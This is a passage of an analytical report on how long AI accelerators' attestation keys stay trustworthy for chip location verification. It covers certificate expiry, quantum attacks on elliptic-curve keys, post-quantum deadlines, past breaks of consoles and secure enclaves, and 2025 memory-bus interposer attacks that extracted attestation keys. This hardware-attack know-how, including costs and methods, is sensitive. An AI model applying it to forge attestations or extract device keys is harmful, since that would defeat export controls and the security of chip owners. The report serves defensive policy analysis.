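An identity key depends on several certificates, which can each expire on a different date. Gu and colleagues count five certificates in the H100's chain. The chip supplies the attestation certificate and its identity certificate. Nvidia's driver supplies three more, for the authority that certified the chip, for the chip model and for the root. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses one it already has, so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one.

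For another product, the switch trays that connect its GPUs, Nvidia manages the root key centrally and holds the next level of keys at headquarters, while each factory has its own authorities that certify devices as they are made (Nvidia, 2026). The factory keys are probably the most exposed because they are used to sign certificates throughout production. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four authorities at the lowest level for one model of switch tray, so the theft of one key need not discredit devices certified under the other three.

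An expired certificate is easier to fix than a stolen key. When an authority's certificate expires, its key is still secret and its signatures are still mathematically sound. The manufacturer can sign a new certificate for the same public key with a later end date, and everything below it verifies as before. On the H100, the upper certificates come with the driver, so Nvidia could renew them in a software update without changing the chip. The chip's own certificate would be harder to change in place. BlueField-3, for instance, keeps its device certificate in write-protected memory. But certificates are public, so a verifier could accept a renewed copy from Nvidia's servers if it were built to.

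According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verifier returns the expiry date of every certificate in an accelerator's chain and marks each certificate as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. Anyone who attests an H100 can therefore see its certificates' expiry dates, but Nvidia's documentation doesn't list them.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, gives a sample result in which the root certificate expires in July 2036 and the certificates below it in July 2032, 2028 and 2026. These dates are illustrative and are not reliable evidence about real accelerators, but they show how a chain can expire from the bottom up. The lowest certificate expired eight weeks after the draft's date, and an accelerator bought that summer for six years of service would also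 outlast the next certificate up.

Device makers can keep a device certificate from expiring by giving it an end date of 31 December 9999, which the usual certificate standard uses to mean no real end date. But the OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, part of a standard for industrial equipment, warns that nobody can completely verify the device once the certificate of the authority above it expires, even if the device's own certificate never does. It advises manufacturers to keep certificates verifiable for the device's expected lifetime.

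AMD and Intel gave their root certificates more time before they expire. The root for AMD's third generation of server processors is valid from 2020 to 2045, and Intel's is valid from 2018 to the end of 2049. Their certificates for individual processors last about seven years, but either company can issue a new one whenever a verifier asks, without involving the processor.

The shortest validity period confirmed in Nvidia's published material applies to a server. Before trusting a certificate, a verifier checks with Nvidia's status service whether it has been revoked, and the service signs its reply. In the example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, the reply is valid for 24 hours. The certificate for the signing key is valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. Its issuer is a certificate authority for the H100's chip family. Judging by its name, that authority certifies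 the reference values for firmware rather than the chips themselves.

That certificate has now expired, and Nvidia has presumably replaced it. Replacing it would require no change to any accelerator. Each certificate lasts three years, so a service that supports a design for eight years needs three in a row. The manufacturer has to keep issuing them long after the last chip leaves the factory.

If the certificate were not renewed in time, a strict verifier would reject every accelerator that depends on the service on the same day, so a rejection would no longer distinguish a smuggled accelerator from a legitimate one. A lenient verifier would ignore the expired certificate and accept the legitimate chips, but then anyone who had stolen the retired server key could report revoked chips as good.

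### How Microsoft replaced its 2011 certificates

Personal computers are a very large example of scheduled key rotation on hardware already sold. Secure Boot, a feature of PC firmware, lets startup software run only if it carries a trusted signature. Most Windows PCs sold since 2012 trust 15-year certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Two expired in June 2026, and another, for Windows' own startup software, expired in October.

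In February 2024, more than two years before the first expiry, Microsoft announced that it would gradually roll out replacements dated 2023 through Windows updates. The firmware accepts a replacement only with the right signature. Microsoft holds a key that can authorize changes to the list of trusted signers, but replacing that key requires a signature from the PC's manufacturer. Microsoft therefore had to collect signatures from PC makers. A PC could miss the replacements if its maker had gone out of business or lost its key, or if its version of Windows no longer received updates.

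Microsoft said that PCs without the new certificates would still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but would stop receiving new protections for the earliest stage of startup, including additions to the list of banned startup software. PC firmware generally doesn't check the expiry date when it verifies a signature, so a PC that misses the deadline keeps working but gradually becomes less secure. Location verification could fail abruptly at the deadline, because the verifier is a server that can check the date and may well enforce it.

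The PC rotation was feasible because the firmware keeps the certificates in rewritable memory and they contain only public keys, so nobody had to deliver a secret to millions of machines. Most owners also wanted the update to succeed, or at least had no reason to block it. An accelerator's upper certificates could be replaced in much the same way, but its fused identity key could not, even if the owner cooperated.

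Even on PCs, a machine that has received the 2023 certificates normally still trusts those from 2011. Microsoft made banning the old Windows certificate a separate step, because doing it too early can stop a PC from starting older recovery disks. If someone had stolen one of the 2011 private keys, PCs that had not taken that step would still run whatever the thief signed.

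## When the signature algorithm itself grows weak

Even if a chip never leaks its private key, someone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate that key from the public one. Quantum computers can solve a few kinds of mathematical problem far faster than ordinary machines, including the one that protects elliptic-curve signatures. Nvidia's published certificates use these signatures.

### From the public key to the private key

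The example certificate that NVIDIA publishes for the H100's chip family contains a 384-bit public key on P-384, a standard elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The private key is a large number k, and the public key is the point

Q = k × G,

where G is a starting point fixed by the standard and k × G means G added to itself k times. By repeated doubling, a computer can get from k to Q in fewer than 800 additions. Nobody knows a comparably quick way back. On a 384-bit curve, the best known methods for ordinary computers take about 2^192 steps, so a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 2 × 10^32 years.

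In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum shortcut. It uses the function

f(u, v) = u × G + v × Q.

Because Q is k × G, this equals (u + kv) × G, and therefore

f(u − k, v + 1) = f(u, v).

The function f repeats whenever u falls by k and v rises by 1, so finding this step reveals the private key k. An ordinary computer has to search for it. A quantum computer evaluates f on a superposition, a single state that combines all the pairs (u, v), and then applies a Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), one measurement recovers k more than half the time.

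Longer keys offer little protection against a quantum computer, because the work needed to break them grows only with about the cube of the key length. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger keys as a solution for both elliptic-curve signatures and RSA, the other widely used signature method.

### Why signatures fail later than encryption

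An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Recording signatures doesn't give an impostor the same advantage, because each ping carries a new challenge that can only be answered with the private key. Replies from 2027 will remain good evidence of where a chip was that year, as long as the verifier keeps its own dated log. Without a log, someone with a quantum computer in 2035 could forge a reply, or a whole certificate, and date it 2027.

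Once a machine can break the signature algorithm, its operator can compute an accelerator's identity key from the public key in the accelerator's certificate and use it like a stolen copy. The verifier might not know that this had become possible, because a government with such a machine would have good reason to keep it secret.

The quantum computer wouldn't need to be fast either. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that must finish within minutes from "at-rest" attacks on public keys that stay exposed for a long time. An accelerator's public key stays the same for its whole service life, so an attacker could spend months breaking it.

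### How large a machine, and when

Researchers measure the size of such a machine in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a computer has to combine hundreds of them into one reliable logical qubit. Running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation.

Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated the quantum computing resources needed to break one key on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One version of their attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would take about 20 minutes on a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. An earlier estimate for a photonic machine was about 9 million physical qubits.

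They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. The method didn't stay private for long. In June 2026 Schrottenloher, at the French research institute Inria, published circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates than theirs.

A slower machine could be much smaller. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) propose one with 20,000 trapped-ion qubits in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*. They work for IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers. The proposal assumes its error correction will work at that scale.

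Nvidia's 384-bit keys would be harder to break. Babbush and colleagues' rule of about 4.5 logical qubits per bit gives roughly 1,730 for P-384. A formula in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1,950. If the gate count grows with the cube of the key length, P-384 takes 3.4 times as many gates as a 256-bit key. The 20-minute attack would then take a little over an hour, and the 26-day attack about three months. These are rough figures. Schrottenloher's circuit for an arbitrary curve also needs about 50% more gates than his circuit for Bitcoin's curve, which exploits a convenient feature of that curve.

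No machine today is close to this size. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The article also reports that the Google researchers warn against expecting gradual progress. They think advances come from overcoming particular obstacles to scaling, so the number of qubits could stay low for years and then rise quickly. Meanwhile, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 2048-bit RSA key has fallen from 20 million in 2021 to one million in 2025, according to Schrottenloher.

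Forecasts of the date vary widely. Project Eleven predicts that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive by 2030, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*, but the company sells quantum protection for cryptocurrencies and would benefit if customers believed this. Google aims to move its own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029, according to Briefly's *Google Slashes Quantum Resource Requirements for Breaking Cryptocurrency Encryption*, though a cautious company would choose a date well before it expected an attack.

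Specialists surveyed by the Global Risk Institute in 2024 gave, on average, a chance of between one in five and one in three that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist within ten years, though individual answers varied widely. An accelerator sold in 2026 and retired in 2032 would be in use entirely within that period. The survey predates this year's lower estimates, so the same specialists might well be more concerned now.

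### Why the firmware signing key matters most

Suppose a smuggler's government has one slow machine that takes three months to compute each key. It would need about 2,500 years to compute the identity keys of 10,000 accelerators. The fast machine could compute them in a little over a year.

The government would need only one run to break the firmware signing key. It could then sign its own firmware, and every chip that trusts the key would accept it. On any design whose firmware can reach the identity key, the forged firmware could copy that key out, and the rest of the work would need only ordinary software. An anti-rollback counter wouldn't block the forged firmware, because the government can give it any version number.

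A quantum computer cannot recover the public key from the fused hash, but anyone can read the full key in a firmware file after the first release. A spare signing key would be safe until the manufacturer published its public half. But switching to a spare requires an update that retires the broken key, and a smuggler would not install it.

Breaking a certificate authority's key also takes just one run. The manufacturer can recover from this more easily because it can replace that key without changing any chip, and a registry of genuine public keys would expose any invented devices.

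### The official timetables

The US government's deadlines reflect the difference between encryption and signatures. In June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) ordered civilian agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key establishment, the step that sets up encryption, by the end of 2030. The deadline for quantum-resistant digital signatures is a year later, at the end of 2031. The order cites the risk that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later.

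National security systems follow a separate schedule, set by the National Security Agency (NSA) in its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The NSA treats firmware signatures as more urgent than other signatures. According to its FAQ, firmware-signing algorithms are often "locked in for the life of a system" because the part of a device that checks the signatures is hard to update.

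The table below lists the main dates and how old an accelerator installed in a data center in mid-2026 will be at each one. The dates for national security systems come mostly from a slide presentation by Stern (2026).

| Deadline | Requirement | Age of the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant | Six months |
| 2030 | All equipment on those systems should be capable of it, and civilian agencies must have moved key establishment | Four and a half years |
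| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant, and civilian agencies must have moved signatures | Five and a half years |
| 2035 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms, under its proposed plan | About nine years |

With a six-year service life, the accelerator would run until mid-2032, about half a year past the 2031 deadline. If it stayed in service for eight or nine years, as older chips have at some cloud companies, it would run until close to NIST's proposed cut-off. In the earlier worked example, where the design is frozen in 2027 and the last chip is retired in 2037, chips would still be running two years after that cut-off.

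Systems that already have a validation are an exception and can keep their approval until it expires, according to *The 2027 Procurement Gate*. The schedule has also become stricter, because the government's program for evaluating commercial security products will make CNSA 2.0 mandatory from January 2028, according to atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027*. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinded one of the older memoranda behind the migration but kept the policy that sets the commercial algorithms.

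None of these rules covers an accelerator in a private data center in Singapore. The NSA says it isn't dictating algorithms to anyone outside national security systems. The rules could still affect location verification if the Commerce Department's verifier counted as a high-impact federal system. The verifier would then have to stop relying on elliptic-curve signatures by the end of 2031. Many accelerators sold in 2026 would still be in use and unable to sign any other way, so the government would have to grant an exception or lose the ability to verify their locations.

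The rules may also affect chips sold abroad. A manufacturer that wants to sell accelerators for national security systems needs quantum-resistant versions, and it would probably sell the same silicon in other countries.

### Which chips already support new signatures

The NSA approves two main kinds of quantum-resistant signature. ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in August 2024, relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly, and it works for any purpose. The Leighton-Micali scheme, or LMS, relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer, but the signer has to keep count so that it never reuses a one-time key. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can manage this. LMS would be a poor choice for an accelerator that answers one ping a minute, or about 3.2 million signatures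 in six years, and the NSA allows LMS only for firmware and software.

Caliptra, the open-source security block described earlier, has the clearest support. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains it, the first version can require both an elliptic-curve signature and an LMS signature on its own firmware, so an attacker would have to break both. But the identity key in that version still uses an elliptic curve.

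The 2.x versions add ML-DSA. The CHIPS Alliance's boot documentation lists fuses for retiring the manufacturer's elliptic-curve, LMS and ML-DSA keys, and provides for both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA identity certificate, so a verifier could require either signature or both. Version 2.1 includes CHIPS Alliance hardware for ML-DSA at the strength that CNSA 2.0 requires. Signing on this hardware takes about 61 microseconds, which would add only about 6 km to the radius of the circle in a ping-based check.

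These signatures don't protect a key against physical measurement. In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported an attack on Caliptra's ML-DSA hardware that uses measurements of its power consumption. The designers have since added countermeasures, and they found no simple leakage in the critical parts when they tested with up to a million power measurements.

It is harder to tell which accelerators on sale include any of this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises attestation on the Rubin generation, and NVIDIA describes Rubin's confidential computing as the first to cover a whole rack. Neither claim specifies which algorithm signs the attestations, and Rubin's support for quantum-resistant signatures remains unconfirmed. A customer could check by reading a Rubin chip's certificates, since each one lists its signature algorithm. Hopper and Blackwell predate the final ML-DSA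 standard.

AMD wrote about integrating Caliptra into its products in an October 2024 post, which the cryptographer Saarinen cites in a talk description. Whether any current AMD accelerator contains a 2.x version is unconfirmed. The version matters because an accelerator with Caliptra 1.x could have well-protected firmware and still answer pings with a breakable key.

### What an update can add to an older chip

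Firmware can add ML-DSA signing to an older accelerator. The chip could create an ML-DSA key and use its elliptic-curve identity key to sign a certificate for it. This certificate would become worthless once someone could forge the elliptic-curve signature, so the verifier would need to collect each chip's new public key while elliptic-curve signatures were still sound and store it in its own database. It would then check replies against the stored key and ignore the certificate. The chip would need to keep the new private key available through restarts and updates, either by storing it in protected memory or by deriving it again from a fused secret.

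A firmware update that creates a new private key would protect a chip from someone who can only compute its identity key. It would not stop the chip's owner if someone had also broken the firmware signing key. The first code that runs on the chip is built into the silicon, and it checks the next piece of firmware with an algorithm the designers chose. If they chose RSA or an elliptic curve algorithm, no update can replace it. An update can add an ML-DSA check to later stages, but forged firmware could take control before those stages begin. It could then use the new private key, and perhaps copy it, because the update gave firmware access to that key.

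An early enrollment would also accept any impostor already using a stolen identity key, so the verifier would want an inspection or another independent check at the same time. For accelerators sold with boot code that checks only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, enrollment would help only until someone computes the firmware signing key.

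## How attacks on a fixed chip design improve with time

A smuggler with an accelerator on a workbench can already try to read the identity key out of the chip or take over the firmware that uses it, whereas calculating the key would take a quantum computer that nobody has yet. Updates can fix some firmware flaws, but the silicon never changes after it leaves the factory, while attackers learn more and their tools get cheaper.

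Game consoles are the best-documented example of this contest. The maker wants a console to run only software it has signed, but some owners want to run whatever they like, and they have the machine at home for years. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, which provide confidential computing on a processor, including remote attestation, are a closer match to an accelerator's attestation. Security keys, the small USB devices people use to log in to websites, also hold a private key that nobody should be able to copy.

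### How long protected chips have lasted

For each product, the table below gives the dates of a serious public break and a lasting break, in years from first sale. In a serious public break, outsiders demonstrated a way past one of the product's main protections. A lasting break is one that the maker could not repair with an update to units already sold.

| Product and first sale | First serious public break | First lasting break | Access and cost of the lasting break | How far it reached |
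|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360, November 2005 | February 2007 (1.3 years) | August 2011 (5.8 years) | An opened console and an add-on board for tens of dollars | Most consoles, one at a time |
| PlayStation 3, November 2006 | January 2010 (3.2 years) | December 2010 (4.1 years) | No extra hardware, because researchers calculated Sony's signing key | The whole design at once |
| Xbox One, November 2013 | Mid-2024 (10.6 years) | March 2026 (12.3 years) | An opened console and custom-built tools, at an unclear cost | The original model, one at a time |
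| Intel SGX, 2015 | August 2018 (3 years) | September 2025 (4.5 years after the affected server chips went on sale) | Access to the motherboard and $50 to $1,000 of hardware | Every chip of that generation, one at a time |
| Nintendo Switch, March 2017 | December 2017 (0.8 years) | April 2018 (1.1 years) | A USB cable and a piece of wire | Every console made until mid-2018, one at a time |
| AMD SEV, June 2017 | May 2018 (0.9 years) | May 2018 (0.9 years) | Software only, with control of the server | Every first-generation chip, one at a time |
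| YubiKey 5 security key (Infineon chip), September 2018 | September 2024 (6 years) | September 2024 (6 years) | An opened device and about $11,000 of equipment | Every device with the flawed code, one at a time |
| PlayStation 5, November 2020 | October 2022 (1.9 years) | December 2025 (5.1 years), if the leaked keys are real | Unknown | The whole design, though without an immediate jailbreak |

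The first serious break came after a median of about two and a half years, and the first lasting break after a median of just under five. Choosing the dates takes some judgment, since hobbyists usually find several small flaws before a big one. The times vary widely whichever dates are chosen.

Most of the lasting breaks are class breaks, but the attacker still has to repeat the work on each unit. The PlayStation 3 break was worse for Sony because anyone with the private signing key could sign software for every console sold until then. Sony's signatures reused a number that the algorithm requires to be random each time, so the key could be calculated from published signatures. An accelerator's firmware signing key carries the same risk if its manufacturer makes a comparable mistake.

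The Nintendo Switch is the nearest precedent for Nvidia, which designed the console's processor, the Tegra X1. Researchers found a flaw in the read-only code that the processor runs first. By then Nintendo had shipped more than 17 million consoles, and it could not change that code on any of them. The processor had also been on sale in other products since 2015, so attackers had had about three years to study it.

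The Xbox One is the best evidence that a mass-market chip can resist attack for years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports the first compromise of the console's boot ROM, its read-only startup code, in the 12 years since release. Markus Gaasedelen presented the attack, which briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) recounts that he could not see what was happening inside the chip and had to develop new tools to find out. The attack compromises the console completely and gives access to its security processor. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* adds that the attack is complex and works only on the original model.

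The PlayStation 5 entry is the least certain. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* reports that late on 31 December 2025, console hackers began discussing data said to contain the keys in the console's boot ROM. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes the leak as alleged and explains that the keys would let people try to decrypt and study the code that starts the console. Sony could replace the keys only by putting new chips in future units.

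The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists repeated breaks of SGX. In 2017, researchers published side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Foreshadow read SGX's protected memory in 2018, and three more classes of attack followed in 2019. The blog also reports that on 31 March 2026 a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root SGX key, held in hardware fuses, from Gemini Lake, a low-cost Intel processor that had been on sale for about eight years. This account comes from one blog and concerns a low-cost chip, but a key in fuses is the same kind of target as an accelerator's identity key.

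### A flaw that certification missed for 14 years

Security chips, like those in passports and bank cards, should be the hardest products in the table to break. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in the software library that many of Infineon's security chips use to make elliptic-curve signatures. The duration of one step in the calculation depends on secret data. Someone who holds the chip and records its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes can later work out the private key.

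Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5. Yubico designed the device so that nobody could change its firmware, which keeps attackers out but also meant that the company couldn't repair the keys it had already sold. The attack copies one key at a time, and the equipment costs about as much as a used car.

The flaw had been in Infineon's library for about 14 years and had gone undetected in around 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, the smartcard standard described earlier. In those evaluations, professional laboratories try to extract keys by physical measurement. An accelerator's manufacturer could commission the same kind of evaluation, and it would probably remove many weaknesses, but the EUCLEAK case is a reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a signing key is safe for a decade.

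### Which breaks never reach the table

The table includes only published attacks. Hobbyists and academics publish for recognition, but an intelligence service or a smuggling ring gains more by keeping an attack secret. The EUCLEAK flaw existed for 14 years before Roche found it, and it is not publicly known whether someone else found it first. The true times to a first break may therefore be shorter than those in the table, perhaps much shorter for products that governments care about.

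Other omissions make chips look weaker than they are, because the table lists only products that someone eventually broke. It leaves out the H100, for example, which has been on sale for about four years with no public extraction of its identity key so far.

A chip can also last a long time without being strong if few people want to break it. The Xbox One lasted 12 years partly because of good engineering, since TweakTown reports that numerous attempts to break it failed. But from 2016 Microsoft also let owners run home-made software in a developer mode, which removed a common reason to attack a console. SGX, by contrast, attracted attacks from university researchers all over the world, partly because breaking it made for a good paper. *SGX.fail* reports that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks against nearly every deployment of this kind of technology.

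Hobbyists have rarely tried to attack accelerators, because few people can afford to ruin one. Location verification would make a copied identity key worth money to smugglers for the first time. Four years without a reported attack before anyone depended on the key are therefore only weak evidence that the chip will resist attacks afterwards.

### Why attacks get cheaper while the chip stays the same

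Developing an attack usually takes expensive equipment, skilled people and many failed attempts. Repeating it takes only what turned out to be necessary, which is often much less.

The equipment needed for an attack can get much cheaper within a few years. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with physical access to a server could learn a good deal about a protected program by watching the traffic between processor and memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite earlier work that put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. They built their own for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated analyzers from second-hand marketplaces.

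That is a factor of 170 in five years, but it does not show a steady price trend. Chuang and colleagues regard the earlier figure as a vast overestimate, so some of the fall comes from correcting that estimate. Their equipment was also slower and monitored only one of a server's memory channels. They made up for this by controlling the software on the machine, which an owner can also do.

Publishing an attack lets others skip the hardest part of developing it. The TEE.fail team released the schematics for its device, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Groups also build on their own earlier work. In 2024 researchers disclosed BadRAM, which broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. A year later the same group defeated this stronger defense with hardware that cost more than BadRAM's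 but less than 50 euros.

Attackers also need units to practice on. Roche worked out much of EUCLEAK on a smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, which, unlike the YubiKey, let him load his own software. The Switch's processor was available on a development board, with a manual that anyone could download. Practicing on an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars is expensive, but its price falls over its service life. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips as consumer graphics cards at a fraction of the data-center price. If the two product lines share a security processor, as seems plausible, an attacker could practice on a graphics card and use the data-center chip only at the end.

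Leaked documents also help attackers. The hackers who stole Nvidia's code-signing certificates in 2022 claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data, and they published some of it, including source code for its graphics drivers. Leaked keys can help too, by letting people study firmware they previously couldn't read. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reports that the PlayStation 5 keys do not enable an immediate jailbreak, but that experts expect them to make future attacks considerably easier. Manufacturers cannot recall leaked material, so it accumulates over time.

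### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three attacks on server processors came out within about a month in autumn 2025. All three put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory. The table lists them with the two earlier attacks.

| Attack | Published | Hardware cost | Memory type | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | 2020 | About $170,000, by the estimate that Chuang and colleagues dispute | DDR4 | The pattern of a protected program's memory use |
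| BadRAM | December 2024 | $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | A way past AMD's protection, until a firmware fix |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under 50 euros | DDR4 | Protected memory on Intel chips, and false attestations on AMD chips |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | The key that signs a server's SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel's provisioning certification key, and signing keys from protected programs on AMD chips |

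These attacks exploit a weakness that the designers knowingly accepted as a trade-off. To encrypt large amounts of memory at full speed, server processors use a method that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The older SGX chips for personal computers used a stronger method that could protect only 512 MB, while the newer servers protect up to a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues.

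WireTap and Battering RAM need DDR4, an older memory standard. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* noted at the time that neither applied directly to DDR5 or to TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines. On 28 October, four weeks after the Battering RAM announcement, TEE.fail showed that DDR5 and TDX offered much less protection than this suggested. Chuang and colleagues took attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date, so a verifier checking for old firmware would have found nothing wrong.

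KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Britain, says the attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard and leaves no trace. A maintenance worker could do it, and the owner of an accelerator has far more time and privacy.

The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel replied that the two DDR4 attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. It added that a mode on its newer processors, which checks for altered memory, gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode does not protect against an attacker who only reads memory. After the TEE.fail attack appeared, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated that such physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus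 Interposition* (2025) stated that, for the same reason, the company planned no mitigations.

Intel could have done little for chips already sold since, as it told the researchers, no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. The researchers expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A manufacturer can fix the weakness only in its next design.

Keysight calls WireTap and Battering RAM "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attacks. Stealing a processor's key compromises only that processor's identity, but a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor cannot tell whether a signature came from the stolen key. One theft therefore undermines its trust in all of them. Location verification is less exposed to this problem if it uses a registry, because an attacker can then use each stolen key to fake the location of only one chip.

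Chuang and colleagues report that, in response to TEE.fail, several blockchain projects were adopting methods to confirm that hardware was in a secure cloud data center, or were listing individual processors known to be in safe places. In its reply to the DDR4 attacks, Intel similarly advised users to understand how well a platform's owner protects it physically. Location verification by ping instead uses the chip's signature as evidence of its location. If a system also trusted the signature because of that location, it would have no independent evidence for either.

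### What TEE.fail did and did not show about Nvidia

SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract attestation keys that an attacker can use to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. The researchers took their keys from Intel processors, not from a GPU.

In Nvidia's confidential computing, a customer checks two attestations, one from the server's processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation with the stolen Intel key and paired it with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer. The toolkit they tested, dstack, accepted the pair, and they ran two applications without any of the promised protection while passing Nvidia's checks. The GPU had signed its attestation correctly, and its identity key stayed inside it.

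Borrowing another GPU's signature would not defeat a well-designed ping. If the other GPU were far away, the timing would expose it, and if it were nearby, the signature would fail as long as the landmark checks which accelerator signed. The attack matters more for a location check that accepts an attestation without timing it, or that relies on the server's processor to confirm which GPU it is connected to.

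No one is publicly known to have extracted the identity key of a data-center GPU. The 2025 method does not carry over easily because an H100's memory sits inside the same package as the GPU, leaving no socket for an interposer, and a well-designed security processor does not need to store an identity key in that memory. The attacks on the Xbox One and the Infineon chips are better models for what an owner might try, because they targeted the chip itself. In 2021, hobbyists also reported defeating the secure mode of a small security processor in the Switch's Tegra X1. That processor belongs to a family Nvidia has long used in its GPUs. The H100 has newer defenses, and nobody outside Nvidia has published a serious test of them. Since Nvidia puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, the lack of a public break probably owes as much to few attempts as to the chip's strength.

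### How much AI could speed this up

There is still little public evidence on AI and attacks against protected chips, and most of it predates 2026. Tests of general hacking skill are a poor substitute because an AI system that breaks into a simulated company network can probe the software thousands of times an hour at no cost, and can start again whenever something goes wrong. But a chip is a physical object that behaves slightly differently each time it is attacked and may stop working.

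The strongest evidence concerns AI's ability to find flaws by reading code. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that its AI assistant Security Copilot had helped find 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer's operating system. Microsoft estimated that the assistant had saved about a week of work on the first of them. A bootloader resembles the code that checks an accelerator's firmware, though open-source bootloaders are easier to analyze because anyone can read them. Makers often encrypt their most sensitive firmware, which prevents an AI system from finding flaws by reading it. Leaked keys, like the PlayStation 5's, would therefore help an attacker with good AI tools more than one without.

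Machine learning has also helped analyze physical measurements for years. In 2023, Google researchers published a deep-learning system that recovered secrets from the power consumption of four hardened implementations of elliptic-curve signatures. Specialists normally design such an analysis by hand for each target, but the system needed little of that work. It reduces the expertise an attacker needs, though someone still has to take the measurements.

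An attack on an accelerator would probably combine these steps. An AI assistant could speed up studying the firmware, choosing where to look, writing measurement software and interpreting results. It would help less with steps that wait on equipment, such as opening packages, or with replacing ruined chips. If half of a two-year project is analysis and AI makes that half ten times faster, the project still takes a little over 13 months. That split is a guess, and a published attack that recorded how long each step took with and without AI would be much better evidence. AI would speed up attacks that work through firmware alone by more, but a manufacturer can also block those most easily with an update.

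### A formula for the chance of lasting

A simple model turns these times into a chance that a design is still unbroken after t years:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)^k)

Here m is the median time to a break, so half of all designs have been broken by year m, whatever the value of k. The exponent k determines how the yearly risk of a break changes as an unbroken design ages. If k = 1, the risk is the same every year, as if attackers never improved. If k is above 1, the risk grows because equipment gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates.

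Suppose m is 5 years. At k = 1, a design has a 13% chance of being broken in any given year. At k = 2, the chance is under 3% in the first year, but a design that has lasted seven years has a 34% chance of being broken in the eighth. For the first five years, a design is more likely to remain unbroken at k = 2 than at k = 1, and after that it is less likely to.

In the worked example, eight years pass between the first sale of an accelerator and the retirement of the last one. The chance of lasting that long is

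S(8) = 2^(−8/5) = 33% at k = 1, and

S(8) = 2^(−(8/5)^2) = 17% at k = 2.

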